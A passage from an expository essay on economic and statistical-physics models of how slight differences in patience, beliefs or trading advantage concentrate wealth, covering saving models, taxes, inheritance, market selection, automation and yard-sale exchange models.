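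Becker's result describes a steady state but doesn't establish whether the economy reaches it. In *On Ramsey's conjecture*, Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved that it does if time is continuous and households foresee future prices correctly. Under these conditions, the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time, whatever the starting distribution. But in discrete time, economists including Sorger have constructed equilibria that cycle or behave chaotically, and there is one in which the most patient household repeatedly falls back to owning no capital.

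Mitra and Sorger also proved that every equilibrium in continuous time is efficient, meaning that no other investment path raises total consumption at some moments without lowering it at others. So capital can become as concentrated as possible in a population of savers without the waste that uses up nearly the whole prize in a large lottery contest.

Two assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to a biased population. The first is that a single household is more patient than all the rest. If 10,000 households share the lowest discount rate, the capital goes to them as a group, and nothing in the mechanism favours one of them over another. Mitra and Sorger also assume that every household takes the interest rate as given, as a minor player would. A household that owned the whole capital stock would be a major player, since it could hold back investment to keep the return high, and it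 should have stopped behaving like a small agent long before it owned everything.

The less patient households keep their wages only because they can't borrow against them. In a version of the model by the economist Truman Bewley that allows such borrowing, these households in effect sell off their future wages, and their consumption falls to zero in finite time.

### How long it takes

Suppose that utility is the logarithm of consumption and that there are no wages. A household then spends a constant fraction $\rho$ of its wealth each year, whatever the interest rate, so its wealth grows at $r - \rho$. For two groups with discount rates $\rho_1 < \rho_2$, the ratio of their wealth is

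$$\frac{w_1(t)}{w_2(t)} = \frac{w_1(0)}{w_2(0)}\; e^{(\rho_2 - \rho_1)\,t} .$$

The return cancels out, so the ratio grows at the difference in discount rates whether the return is 2%, 50% or changing over time.

If 1% of the agents are slightly more patient than the others and start with 1% of the wealth, the ratio of their wealth to everyone else's must rise from 1/99 to 1 before they own half. The time this takes is $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$ divided by the difference in discount rates.

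| Difference in discount rates | Patient group's share after 100 years | Years until it owns half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 2.7% | 460 |
| 0.1 points | 1.1% | 4,600 |
| 0.01 points | 1.01% | 46,000 |

The size of the bias determines how fast the model reaches its end point but does not change the end point. In a contest with quadratic costs, however, a bias of 0.1% produced a difference of 0.1% that did not grow.

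When a patient group of 10,000 agents in a population of a million owns half of all resources, its share of resources is 50 times its share of the population. Each member still holds only 0.005% of the total, and the effective number of agents is still about 40,000, so one group has outgrown another without any individual becoming nearly large enough to matter.

Time in the formula is measured in the agents' discounting steps, so a shift that takes centuries with yearly steps can be much faster with shorter ones. If the patient group has a discount factor of 0.96 per step and the others have 0.95, the patient group holds half the wealth after about 440 steps. That is less than eight hours for agents that reinvest once a minute.

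When households earn wages, a slightly impatient minority can lose its capital within a lifetime, whereas a slightly patient minority needs centuries to acquire everybody else's. Suppose nearly everybody discounts at 4%, the interest rate is therefore 4%, and wages make up 60% of income. A lone household that discounts at 5% and starts with the average amount of capital will, again with log utility, have spent all of it after about 73 years. At a discount rate of 4.1%, this takes about 535 years. The household can run its capital down to nothing because it can then live on its wages, while a household without wages would have to make its wealth last forever.

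### Income risk keeps the others in the game

Households in Becker's model face no earnings risk. *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving* (Aiyagari, 1994) models a large population whose earnings fluctuate and who can't insure against it. People then save as a precaution, even if they would otherwise prefer to spend. Their savings push the interest rate below the discount rate, so anyone who has become rich through a run of luck starts to spend the fortune down.

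Achdou and colleagues prove that wealth in this economy has a finite upper limit. They also prove that people reach the borrowing limit after a long enough spell of low income, and that a positive fraction of the population is exactly at that limit. Under common utility functions, the very rich spend roughly in proportion to their wealth, much as if they had no wages. With log utility, a large fortune therefore shrinks at about $\rho - r$ a year.

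This reduces the effect of differences in patience. Less patient people keep some savings because they too fear a bad year, so the patient no longer end up with everything. But small differences still matter a great deal when the discount rate is close to the interest rate. If the interest rate is 4%, somebody with a discount rate of 5% takes about 70 years to halve a large fortune, compared with 140 years at 4.5% and nearly 700 at 4.1%.

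Risk alone produces little inequality. In the working-paper version, Aiyagari (1993) finds that precaution raises the economy's saving rate by less than three percentage points. Wealth in the model is more unequal than income, as in reality, but the gap is much too small.

*Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (Krusell and Smith, 1998) combines income risk with small differences in patience. Agents have one of three quarterly discount factors, 0.9858, 0.9894 or 0.9930, which correspond to discount rates of about 5.7%, 4.3% and 2.8% a year. At any time, 80% of the population has the middle value and 10% has each of the others. An agent's discount factor can change, which represents one generation replacing another, and an agent at either extreme stays there for 50 years on average.

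| | Everybody equally patient | Three discount factors | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Share of the richest 1% | 3% | 24% | 30% |
| Share of the richest 20% | 35% | 88% | 79% |

A spread in patience of about a point and a half on either side of the average raises the wealth share of the richest 1% eightfold. This is far short of condensation, since that 1% is still a large number of people, who together hold a quarter of the wealth. Krusell and Smith chose the spread with American data in mind, so the good match with those data does not establish that patience is the cause. Differences in returns would have much the same effect. *Sources of U.S. Wealth Inequality* draws on Norwegian and Swedish registers in which richer households earn higher average returns, and in the ratio formula an extra point of return is exactly equivalent to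 an extra point of patience.

### A taste for wealth itself

A patient household saves in order to consume later, so it values wealth indirectly. Some economists put wealth directly into the utility function to represent people who enjoy owning things or the status that comes with owning them. The model's outcome then depends on whether this enjoyment tails off as wealth grows.

Suppose it does, and utility is $\ln c + \theta \ln w$, with a small weight $\theta$ on wealth $w$. Without wages or risk, the best plan is to spend a fraction

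$$\frac{\rho}{1+\theta}$$

of wealth each year in place of $\rho$. So the taste works precisely like extra patience. With a discount rate of 5% and $\theta = 0.02$, the agent spends 4.9% a year, and a 1% minority with this taste would need about 4,700 years to own half of everything.

Agents with a taste for status care about $\ln(w/\bar w)$, their wealth relative to the average $\bar w$. Each of them treats the average as fixed and so saves just as before. But when everybody has this taste, relative positions don't change, and the consumption they all gave up to get ahead is wasted, as in the lottery contest but to a lesser degree.

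Now suppose the enjoyment never tails off, and utility is $\ln c + \beta w$. This is the small reward for holdings from the list of slight biases, and it behaves quite differently. As long as $r$ is below $\rho$, a rich enough agent consumes

$$c^* = \frac{\rho - r}{\beta}$$

and not a penny more, however rich it becomes. Measure everything in annual wages, and let the interest rate be 4%, the discount rate 5% and $\beta = 0.001$. The ceiling on consumption is then ten wages a year. An agent that holds less than about 225 years' wages can't sustain that, and it runs its savings down much like anybody else. Above 225 it consumes ten wages and saves all the rest, so its wealth grows without limit, and the richest agents grow fastest.

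Nearly everyone who has the bias therefore shows no sign of it. Agents with identical tastes also diverge depending on where they started, which can concentrate wealth in a few of them, whereas a taste for wealth that tails off only raises the wealth of the biased group as a whole. If labour remains scarce, the accumulation eventually lowers the interest rate, which raises the ceiling on consumption and slows the process.

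Economists disagree about which version is realistic. In a 2026 interview with Patel, the economist Alex Imas argued that a pure taste for accumulation would have dramatic effects, but that preferences don't usually work that way, since people have enough at some point, or they want admiration and build libraries. Philip Trammell, also an economist, replied that exceptions exist today and have existed throughout history. He thinks they haven't taken over the economy because they died and their heirs or foundations spent the money. Imas's point about typical people does little to settle the question, because a few atypical people may be enough to concentrate wealth.

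### Death, inheritance and taxes

Trammell's explanation is easy to put into numbers. Let a fraction $\delta$ of the population die each year, and divide their estates equally among the newborn, of whom a fraction $p$ belongs to the patient group. With log utility and no wages, and with $g$ for the difference in discount rates, the group's share of wealth $s$ changes by

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = g\,s(1-s) - \delta\,(s-p) .$$

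The first term is the compounding advantage, and the second pulls the group's share of wealth back towards its share of the population. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the share of wealth settles at the following levels.

| Deaths per year | Patience differs by 1 point | Patience differs by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 51% | 1.25% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.11% |
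| 2% | 2% | 1.05% |

With even a little mortality, the long-run outcome depends on the size of the bias. Holders of the bias end up with a large share of total wealth if it compounds faster than fortunes break up, and gain almost nothing if it compounds more slowly. The change between these outcomes is sharp and occurs at $\delta = g$.

The equation for the group is the same if estates pass undivided to heirs whose patience is drawn afresh, with a 1% chance of being patient, although individual fortunes may last much longer. The outcome depends on whether the money and the patience stay together. A family trust that forbids descendants to spend the capital keeps them together and brings $\delta$ close to zero, as does an owner who never dies.

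Bouché and Pakhnin show in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* that newcomers can have a similar effect when nobody dies. In their model, the population grows as new agents arrive with no wealth. This keeps capital scarce relative to the population and holds its return above the lowest discount rate. If the return is high enough to make saving worthwhile for less patient agents, they keep some of the capital too. Otherwise the most patient own all of it, as in Becker's model.

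When people look ahead, a flat tax on wealth, paid out again in equal amounts, reduces income inequality but leaves the ownership of capital as concentrated as in Becker's equilibrium. People treat the yearly payment as a wage. The less patient consume it and run down their capital as before, so the patient still end up with all the capital. The tax would pull wealth shares together, as death does, if people instead spent a fixed fraction of their current wealth.

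A tax rate that rises with wealth does change how wealth is divided, because each household stops accumulating when its after-tax return equals its own discount rate. Suppose the marginal tax rate on wealth rises by one percentage point for every tenfold increase in holdings. A household whose discount rate is one percentage point lower than its neighbour's then ends up ten times as rich, but one whose rate is 0.1 points lower ends up only 26% richer, so a slight difference in patience has only a slight effect on wealth.

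A wealth tax or a risk of death also limits accumulation when the taste for wealth never tails off, though less reliably. In the example with a threshold of 225 years' wages, a flat wealth tax of 1% raises the threshold to about 630. A 2% yearly risk of death raises it to about 725, if the agent doesn't care what happens to its fortune afterwards. Neither removes the threshold, so an agent that starts above it still pulls away.

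### Slightly better beliefs

Agents can differ in what they believe as well as in what they want. Economists have long argued that markets transfer wealth from traders with worse beliefs to traders with better ones, an idea called the market selection hypothesis. If it holds, it would limit acquisitive agents, because those whose greed distorts their judgement would eventually lose their money.

*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives a simple example. In each period a coin lands heads or tails, and traders can buy one security that pays out only on heads and another that pays out only on tails. Each trader has log utility, saves a fixed fraction of its wealth and divides these savings between the two securities in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to heads and tails. The price of the heads security is then the wealth-weighted average of the probabilities traders assign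 to heads. If the coin lands heads, and a trader gave heads a probability of 0.6 when the price was 0.5, the trader's share of total wealth rises by a factor of 0.6/0.5. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, with shares of wealth in place of probabilities.

For a wider class of utility functions, a single number decides who can last. Blume and Easley call it the survival index:

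$$\ln \gamma_i - \sum_s q_s \ln \frac{q_s}{q^i_s} .$$

Here $\gamma_i$ is the trader's discount factor, $q_s$ the true probability of outcome $s$, and $q^i_s$ the probability the trader gives it. The sum is zero if the trader's beliefs are exactly right and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market loses everything in the long run.

The index puts patience and accuracy on a common scale, and small errors lower it very little. If the coin is fair, a trader who thinks heads has a probability of 51% loses 0.0002 per round on the index. One who thinks it is 60% loses 0.02, a hundred times as much for an error ten times as large. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that the most accurate traders win when everybody discounts the future equally. When patience differs, a less accurate trader can end up with the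 market's wealth by saving slightly more. For example, a trader with the 1-point error and a discount factor of 0.9503 beats a perfectly accurate rival whose discount factor is 0.95.

Equal indices don't guarantee stability either. Blume and Easley show that when several traders with different beliefs tie for the highest index, each of those with the most extreme beliefs spends a positive fraction of the time consuming nearly everything and a positive fraction consuming nearly nothing. Concentration can therefore occur even when no trader has an advantage, although the rich trader keeps changing.

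Blume and Easley showed earlier, in 1992, that among traders who save at the same rate but invest differently, those who maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth eventually hold all the wealth. Gamblers call this strategy the Kelly rule. For a bet at even odds that wins 51% of the time, the rule is to stake 2% of one's wealth, which then grows by about 0.02% per bet in the long run. Staking 4% reduces long-run growth to zero, and staking more leads to ruin, even though the expected amount of money keeps rising with the stake. An acquisitive bias that leads to larger bets is therefore self-defeating, unlike one that leads to more saving. But selection would take millions of bets to eliminate a slight bias toward larger bets, because staking 2.1% instead of 2% lowers growth by only about 0.00005% per bet.

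These theorems require fairly demanding conditions. Kogan, Ross and colleagues found that selection works if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but not much more generally. Markets also have to be complete, meaning that traders can bet on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley give an example of an incomplete market in which an over-optimistic trader saves too much and comes to dominate as a result. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari, 2013) gives a counterexample to one of Blume and Easley's theorems, on when traders who learn and differ in patience lose everything.

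Another exception comes from changing the standard utility function, which ties a person's dislike of risk to their willingness to shift consumption over time. QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains how a more general form separates the two, so that beliefs can influence how much traders save as well as what they bet on. Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, proved that with this form, traders with less accurate beliefs can survive alongside accurate ones or even dominate them, for broad ranges of plausible parameters.

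The exception most relevant to mean-field models concerns the size of the population. Massari (2019), in *Market selection in large economies*, proved that in a continuum of traders, lucky ones with wrong beliefs can drive out skilled ones. Suppose that on each toss of a fair coin, all the traders who are still solvent bet everything they own, half on heads and half on tails. The winners double their money and the losers are ruined, so total wealth stays the same. After 20 tosses, that wealth belongs to about one trader in a million. In a continuum this can go on forever, because some traders will always have guessed every toss correctly. A real crowd of a million would be down to about one trader by then, and that trader would soon lose everything too. In the long run, a continuum therefore behaves completely differently from a large finite population, and the difference arises just when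 wealth condenses.

### When capital can replace labour

In Becker's model, the people who lose their capital still earn wages, which rise as capital accumulates. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, ask what happens if AI and robots can do all the work. Capital would no longer run short of labour, so its return would stop falling as it accumulated, and nearly all income would go to its owners. They conclude that the wealth gap between those who persistently save more and everyone else would keep widening.

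In Becker's model, the falling return on capital drives the less patient households' capital to zero. Diminishing returns also stop the most patient households' wealth from growing and support everybody else's wages. Hayashi notes that with any constant return, households fall into one class whose wealth grows without limit and another whose wealth shrinks towards zero. If the return is high enough, the second class may be empty. At a return of 10%, for example, households with log utility and discount rates of 4% and 5% grow richer by 6% and 5% a year. The less patient households' share of total wealth shrinks towards zero, but they keep growing richer, whereas in Ramsey's model they end up at subsistence.

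Trammell and Patel discuss remedies that act directly on saving. A flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, would slow the concentration of capital but could still allow it to become complete in the limit, so they favour taxes that rise with wealth. They also propose a minimum rate of spending, like the 5% of assets that American foundations must spend each year, but add that 5% would have little effect if returns were many times higher.

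The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, replies that the conclusion needs several further assumptions, among them that humans remain the main owners of capital and that everybody respects property claims indefinitely and at any scale. That last assumption is demanding because the divergence can take centuries. If people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth, full automation doesn't speed up the divergence, because the return cancels out. If they save a fixed fraction of their income, automation does speed it up. A 1% minority that saves one percentage point more of its income than everybody else needs about 9,200 years to own half of all wealth at a return of 5%, and 460 years at a return of 100%. If it saves ten points more, which is no longer a slight difference, it needs 46 years at the higher return.

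## Exchange models from statistical physics: concentration without planning

Unlike the miners and savers described so far, agents in exchange models don't look ahead or optimize. They meet at random and transfer resources according to a fixed rule, so these models are a good test of how much optimization is needed for resources to become concentrated. The models date from the 1980s and have been studied mostly by physicists. In the simplest of them, one agent ends up with everything, even though every trade is fair and no agent is trying to get rich.

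### Fair bets that end with one owner

In the yard-sale model, which Chakraborti proposed in 2002, two randomly chosen agents meet and a fair coin decides which of them pays the other. The payment is a fraction $f$ of the poorer agent's wealth and represents a mistake, such as overpaying for a second-hand lamp. *Bounding the approach to oligarchy in a variant of the yard-sale model* (2023) explains that the stake is based on the poorer agent's wealth because a poor trader who staked the same fraction of a very rich partner's fortune would go bankrupt on losing.

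Suppose agents A and B start with 100 units each, the stake is 20%, and they win alternately.

| Trade | Winner | Payment | A holds | B holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | A | 20 | 120 | 80 |
| 2 | B | 16 | 104 | 96 |
| 3 | A | 19.2 | 123.2 | 76.8 |
| 4 | B | 15.4 | 107.8 | 92.2 |

Each agent has won twice, but A is almost 16 units ahead. B gained or lost 20% of its current wealth in each trade, and a 20% loss followed by a 20% gain leaves an agent with 96% of what it had. B would have to win about 55% of its trades to keep its wealth from shrinking. In *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2015) attribute A's advantage to the smaller fraction of its wealth that it risks each time, which lets it survive a longer run of losses. Smaller stakes slow this process but don't stop it. The poorer agent's wealth typically halves after about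 34 trades if the stake is 20%, and after about 3,500 if it is 2%.

The same thing happens with any number of agents, a result that *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model* (2023) calls the yard-sale theorem. Every bet is fair, so an agent's expected wealth never changes, and its actual wealth stays between zero and the total. A standard theorem about fair games implies that each agent's wealth must then eventually settle down. But any two agents who still own something will keep meeting, and each meeting moves their wealth by a fraction of the smaller holding. Wealth can therefore settle only if a single agent ends up with all of it.

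An agent's chance of becoming that owner equals its initial share of the total wealth, because its expected wealth stays constant and it finishes with everything or nothing. An agent that starts with 3% of the total has a 3% chance of owning it all. Choosing stakes more cautiously doesn't change these odds.

An edge in exchange does change them. Suppose one of two agents who start out equal wins each trade with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}+\beta$. If stakes are fairly small, its chance of ending up with everything is approximately

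$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2\beta}{f},$$

or 1 if that is smaller. With $\beta = 0.01$ and stakes of 20%, this is 60%. With stakes of 4% or less, the biased agent is practically certain to win, because smaller bets give luck less room to overturn the edge. (The limit of 4% is the same as in the Kelly example.)

In a larger population, trades between two biased agents are still fair, so wealth also condenses within the biased group. The final owner is more likely to come from this group than the group's size would suggest, but every other member ends up with nothing.

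### Growth, luck and spending

The yard-sale model has no growth and no force that pulls wealth back together. Bouchaud and Mézard (2000), in *Wealth condensation in a simple model of economy*, add both. Agent $i$'s wealth changes by

$$\frac{dW_i}{dt} = \eta_i(t)\,W_i + J\,(\overline{W} - W_i).$$

The first term represents luck with investments, where $\eta_i$ varies randomly with variance $2\sigma^2$. In the second, each agent spends a fraction $J$ of its wealth per year, divided equally among all the others, so each agent earns $J$ times the average wealth $\overline{W}$. This is the mean-field version of the model.

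Wealth relative to the average settles into a stable distribution with a power-law tail. The fraction of agents with more than $w$ times the average wealth falls like $w^{-\mu}$ for large $w$, with

$$\mu = 1 + \frac{J}{\sigma^2}.$$

A smaller exponent means a more unequal population. Bouchaud and Mézard suggest that $\sigma$ is about 10% in real investment. If agents also spend 1% of their wealth a year, $\mu$ is 2 and the richest 1% hold about 14% of all wealth. Halving the spending raises their share to about 27%. But $\mu$ is always above 1, so wealth never condenses. With $\mu = 2$, the richest of a million agents typically holds about a thousandth of the total, and rich agents become poor over about a century.

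We can add a slight bias by letting a small minority earn an extra return $g$. If $g$ is below $J$, the minority's average wealth settles at $J/(J-g)$ times that of the rest. With spending at 1% a year, an extra 0.1 percentage points makes its members 11% richer on average, and an extra 0.9 points makes them ten times as rich. Once $g$ reaches $J$, their wealth keeps growing relative to everyone else's, as the patient savers' did when their advantage compounded faster than deaths broke up fortunes. The bias matters more at the very top. With an extra 0.1 points, the minority's own tail exponent is 1.9 instead of 2, so its members are about twice as common among agents with 1,000 times the average wealth as in the whole population.

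Condensation becomes possible when agents have few trading partners. Bouchaud and Mézard simulated a random network in which agents had four partners on average, and $\mu$ dropped below 1 once $J/\sigma^2$ fell below about 0.3. The sum of squared wealth shares then averages $1-\mu$ however large the population is, so at $\mu = 0.5$ the effective number of agents is about two. *Power-law exponent of the Bouchaud-Mézard model on regular random network* (2013) supports the simulations with a calculation for networks in which everybody has the same number of partners. Ichinomiya (2012), in *Bouchaud-Mézard model on a random network*, defines condensation more loosely, as an infinite variance of wealth, and also finds that it begins at stronger exchange than mean-field theory predicts. In this model, assuming that everybody trades with everybody therefore understates the risk of condensation.

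Fixing total wealth can also produce condensation. *Wealth Condensation in Pareto Macro-Economies* represents agents as boxes and units of money as balls. Above a critical number of balls per box, a single box holds a finite fraction of all the balls.

### An advantage for the richer trader, and a tax against it

Boghosian and colleagues return to the yard-sale model and add two opposing forces. The first is a flat wealth tax at rate $\tau$, with the revenue shared equally among all agents. *The Nonuniversality of Wealth Distribution Tails Near Wealth Condensation Criticality* (2020) notes that this moves every agent's wealth a fixed fraction of the way towards the average. The second force biases the coin toss slightly in favour of the richer trader. The bias is proportional to the difference in wealth between the two traders, and a parameter $\zeta$ sets its strength.

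Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, derive how the share $c$ of the single richest agent changes once it has become large:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = c\,\big[\zeta(1-c) - \tau\big].$$

The agent gains $\zeta c(1-c)$ from trading with the others, who own the remaining $1-c$, and pays $\tau c$ in tax. If $\zeta$ is below $\tau$, the tax always takes more than the advantage brings in, so no agent keeps a finite share. If $\zeta$ is above $\tau$, the agent grows until the others have too little left to win, which happens at

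$$c = 1 - \frac{\tau}{\zeta}.$$

For a tax of 2% a year, the two formulas give:

| Advantage divided by tax, $\zeta/\tau$ | Richest agent's final share | Time for its share to double at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | none | its share shrinks |
| 1.01 | 1% | 3,500 years |
| 1.1 | 9% | 350 years |
| 2 | 50% | 35 years |

Even a 1% share is substantial, because a single agent holds it however large the population is. When Boghosian and colleagues simulated 64 to 512 agents, the richest agent's share came closer to the formula's value as the number of agents grew.

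The advantage at the threshold can be very small in any one trade. If agents stake 1% of the poorer trader's wealth and pay a tax of 0.001% after each trade, the threshold is reached when an agent ten average fortunes richer than its partner wins 50.5% of the time. With the same numbers, an agent 1,000 average fortunes richer would win every trade, and for larger gaps the formula gives probabilities above 1. In a large population, the formula only makes sense if stakes are much smaller.

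The form of the advantage also affects how abruptly wealth concentrates. Moukarzel and colleagues had earlier studied a fixed advantage, in which the odds depend on which trader is richer but not on the size of the gap. In their model, one agent ends up owning everything as soon as the threshold is crossed. If the advantage instead grows smoothly from zero as the gap widens, as in the version by Boghosian and colleagues, the richest agent's share also grows smoothly from zero past the threshold.

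In the saving models without death or taxes, the most patient agents eventually held all the wealth, however small their advantage in patience. Here, redistributing a tax to everyone prevents condensation when agents' advantages fall within a certain range.

### A bar for survival that keeps rising

Bartolucci and Bauermann (2026), in *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource*, remove both the tax and the coin toss and study the advantage alone. They have in mind farms competing for a fixed amount of land, or towns for a constant national population. The agents share a fixed total $R$ and meet in random pairs. When agent $i$ meets agent $j$, the amount that passes from $j$ to $i$ is

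$$\Delta_{ij} = \eta\,\big(x_i^{\alpha} - x_j^{\alpha}\big),$$

where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their holdings and $\eta$ is a small constant. A negative value means that $i$ pays $j$. The poorer agent therefore always pays the richer one, but never more than it has. An agent that reaches zero drops out for good.

The exponent $\alpha$ determines how the advantage grows with size. If both agents become four times as large, the transfer doubles for $\alpha = \tfrac12$, quadruples for $\alpha = 1$ and grows eightfold for $\alpha = \tfrac32$. The advantage therefore shrinks relative to the agents' holdings in the first case, stays the same in the second and grows in the third.

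In a large population, an agent meets a fair sample of all the others, so its holdings follow the mean-field law

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = b\,\big[x^{\alpha} - x_c(t)^{\alpha}\big],$$

where $b$ measures the strength of the bias (it combines $\eta$ with the rate of meetings), and $x_c^{\alpha}$ is the average of $x^{\alpha}$ over the agents that are still active. Agents above the critical size $x_c$ grow and agents below it shrink.

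Bartolucci and Bauermann take the idea of a critical size from emulsions, where large droplets grow by absorbing material from small ones. Most importantly, the critical size rises over time. For $\alpha = 1$, it is the average holding of the survivors. If 1,000 agents start with an average of 100 units, an agent with 120 is growing. When half of the agents have dropped out, the average is 200. If our agent has reached only 180, it is now shrinking, although it had only gained until the average exceeded its holding.

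How fast the critical size rises depends on $\alpha$.

- Below 1, it grows as a power of time, $t^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. For $\alpha = \tfrac12$, it grows like $t^2$, and one minus the Gini coefficient falls like $t^{-2}$. No survivor ends up with more than four times the critical size, so the survivors remain fairly similar while there are fewer and fewer of them.
- At exactly 1, it grows exponentially. Holdings among the survivors follow an exponential distribution, whose Gini coefficient is ½, and the Gini coefficient of the whole population approaches 1 exponentially fast.
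- Above 1, it becomes infinite after a finite time. A vanishing fraction of the agents takes everything and the mean-field description breaks down. The shape of the distribution on the way there depends on who was far ahead at the beginning.

The first two results also require that the initial distribution have no heavy upper tail. For $\alpha = \tfrac12$, Bartolucci and Bauermann compared the theory with simulations of individual agents whose initial holdings differed by only about 1%. The critical size and the Gini coefficient followed the predicted powers of time, and the rescaled distributions collapsed onto the predicted shape. Later, so few agents were left that random fluctuations dominated.

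#### What a smaller bias changes

For $\alpha = 1$, the Gini coefficient of the whole population at late times is

$$G(t) = 1 - \frac{N_s}{2N_0}\,e^{-b\,(t-t_s)},$$

where $N_0$ is the initial number of agents and $N_s$ the number still active at the time $t_s$ when the distribution has reached its final shape. The bias $b$ appears only multiplied by time, and the same is true of the growth law itself. A bias that is ten times smaller therefore takes the population through exactly the same distributions ten times more slowly and ends in the same place.

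If the bias is 1% a year and initial holdings differ by about 1%, the differences grow by a factor of $e$ every century. After around 460 years they are as large as the average holding, and agents drop out in large numbers. The number of survivors then falls tenfold every 230 years. With a bias of 0.1%, these times are 4,600 and 2,300 years. For most of the initial 460 or 4,600 years, holdings would look nearly equal.

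The advantage in this model belongs to whoever is richer at the moment, so there is no biased group. But we can add a single biased agent whose holdings count for a fraction $\beta$ more than they really are when it meets others. For $\alpha = 1$, and until the first agents drop out, its difference $d$ from the average holding $\bar x$ follows

$$d(t) \approx \big(d(0) + \beta\bar x\big)\,e^{bt} - \beta \bar x .$$

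A 1% bias thus helps an agent as much as starting out 1% richer. If initial holdings vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1%, the biased agent has an 84% chance of ending up among those whose holdings grow, compared with 50% for an unbiased agent. With a 0.1% bias, its chance is 54%. Whether a slight bias decides who survives therefore depends on its size relative to the random differences in initial holdings.

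#### How much the assumptions matter

These results assume a fixed total, no redistribution and no return from ruin. Redistribution matters most. If we add the flat tax from the previous model, with $\alpha = 1$ and everybody still active, an agent's holdings change by

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (b - \tau)\,(x - \bar x).$$

Differences in holdings grow if the bias exceeds the tax and disappear if it doesn't. With a tax of 0.5% a year, a bias of 1% makes holdings diverge, whereas a bias of 0.1% leads to equality. The claim that a smaller bias leads to the same outcome therefore holds only when nothing evens out holdings.

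The critical size rises because bankruptcy is permanent. For $\alpha = 1$, it equals $R$ divided by the number of active agents, so it would stay constant if a newcomer replaced each bankrupt agent.

Bartolucci and Bauermann also assume that each agent trades at a constant rate however few partners remain. If each pair of agents meets at a constant rate instead, trade becomes rarer as agents drop out, and the critical size grows as though $\alpha$ were lower by one. In the linear case, the critical size then grows in proportion to time instead of exponentially, and a winner-takes-all outcome in finite time requires $\alpha$ above 2. They add that their model can't explain where a bias comes from or how to counter it.

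#### An advantage that fades with size

Satur (2026), in *Mean-field dynamics of attractive resource interaction*, studies the opposite kind of rule. In each step, agent $i$'s share $p_i$ of the resource grows in proportion to

$$1 + c_i\,\frac{1-p_i}{n-1},$$

after which all $n$ shares are rescaled to add up to one. The constant $c_i$ describes how favourable the agent's conditions are. The bonus shrinks as the agent's share grows, so agents with equal constants end up with equal shares even if they start far apart. If the constants differ, then under a technical condition the final shares follow the formula for the lottery contest, with $c_i$ in place of the value of the prize, and agents whose constants are too low end up with nothing.

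The rule therefore magnifies slight differences as strongly as the contest did, although these agents don't optimize anything. But the system approaches equilibrium slowly. With 1,000 agents and all constants equal to 1, a small departure from equilibrium takes about a million steps to shrink by a factor of $e$. The pull towards equilibrium is similarly weak in the lottery contest.

### When agents choose their trades

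*Evolution of the distribution of wealth in an economic environment* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2013) connects exchange models to mean-field games. Each agent's cost depends on the differences between its wealth and that of its trading partners. The agent continually adjusts its wealth in the direction that lowers this cost fastest, treating everyone else's wealth as fixed. If the cost grows with the square of the differences, the resulting wealth distribution is the one Bouchaud and Mézard found, with a power-law tail and no condensation.

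A follow-up, *Evolution of wealth in a nonconservative economy driven by local Nash equilibria* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2014), lets total wealth change and makes agents averse to risk, so that they trade more when the market is predictable. Trade still pulls wealth towards a common target. The pull weakens as the market becomes less predictable, but never drops below the level at which $\mu$ equals 2.

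The cost function in both papers rewards agents for having wealth similar to their partners' or for being near a target. This assumed goal, not the ability to choose, softens the condensation, so the results don't show that strategic agents in general avoid it. These agents are also short-sighted. Barker (2019), in *From mean field games to the best reply strategy*, shows that their behaviour corresponds to planning over a very short horizon and then starting again, and warns that it needn't come close to the equilibrium of the full game with long-term planning.

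Choice has a clearer effect in *A Model of Wealth Accumulation* (Gibaud and Weibull, 2018). Two randomly matched people find an opportunity worth $v$, and each decides whether to cooperate or fight. Two cooperators split it, and a fighter takes everything from a cooperator. If both fight, one wins $v$ and the other loses $c$. When $c$ is larger than $v$, the stable strategy is to fight with probability $v/c$. Each person's gains and losses accumulate over time, and occasionally someone's wealth or debt is reset to zero.

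With $v = 2$ and $c = 4$, a simulated population of 2,000 people had an average wealth of about 10 and a median of 6, so the distribution was skewed but far from condensation. Gibaud and Weibull prove that the long-run distribution doesn't depend on where people start. This is due to the random wipe-outs, which work much like death in the saving models.

They then make the outcome of a fight depend on wealth, so the richer side almost always wins. Being rich becomes self-reinforcing, and the standard deviation of wealth rises from 13.8 to 16.9. But average wealth rises more, from 10.2 to 16.6, so the spread relative to the average falls by about a quarter. This happens because poorer agents can see that they would lose, so they give way. They miss out on the opportunity but keep what they have, whereas an agent in the yard-sale model has to accept every bet.

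Another of their simulations comes closer to an acquisitive bias. They made a tenth of the population fight 90% of the time instead of 50%. A single person who did this would earn as much as anybody else, but members of the aggressive tenth sometimes met one another and fell behind as a group. From the payoffs, we can work out that the bias lowers everybody's income in this game. The others earn 16% less per encounter than before, and the aggressive tenth earn about 8% less than that. If everybody instead fights 51% of the time, average income drops by 4%.

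So choice limits concentration when weaker agents can refuse an unfavourable contest without losing what they already own, but much less when they can only reduce their stakes.

### The economists' objections

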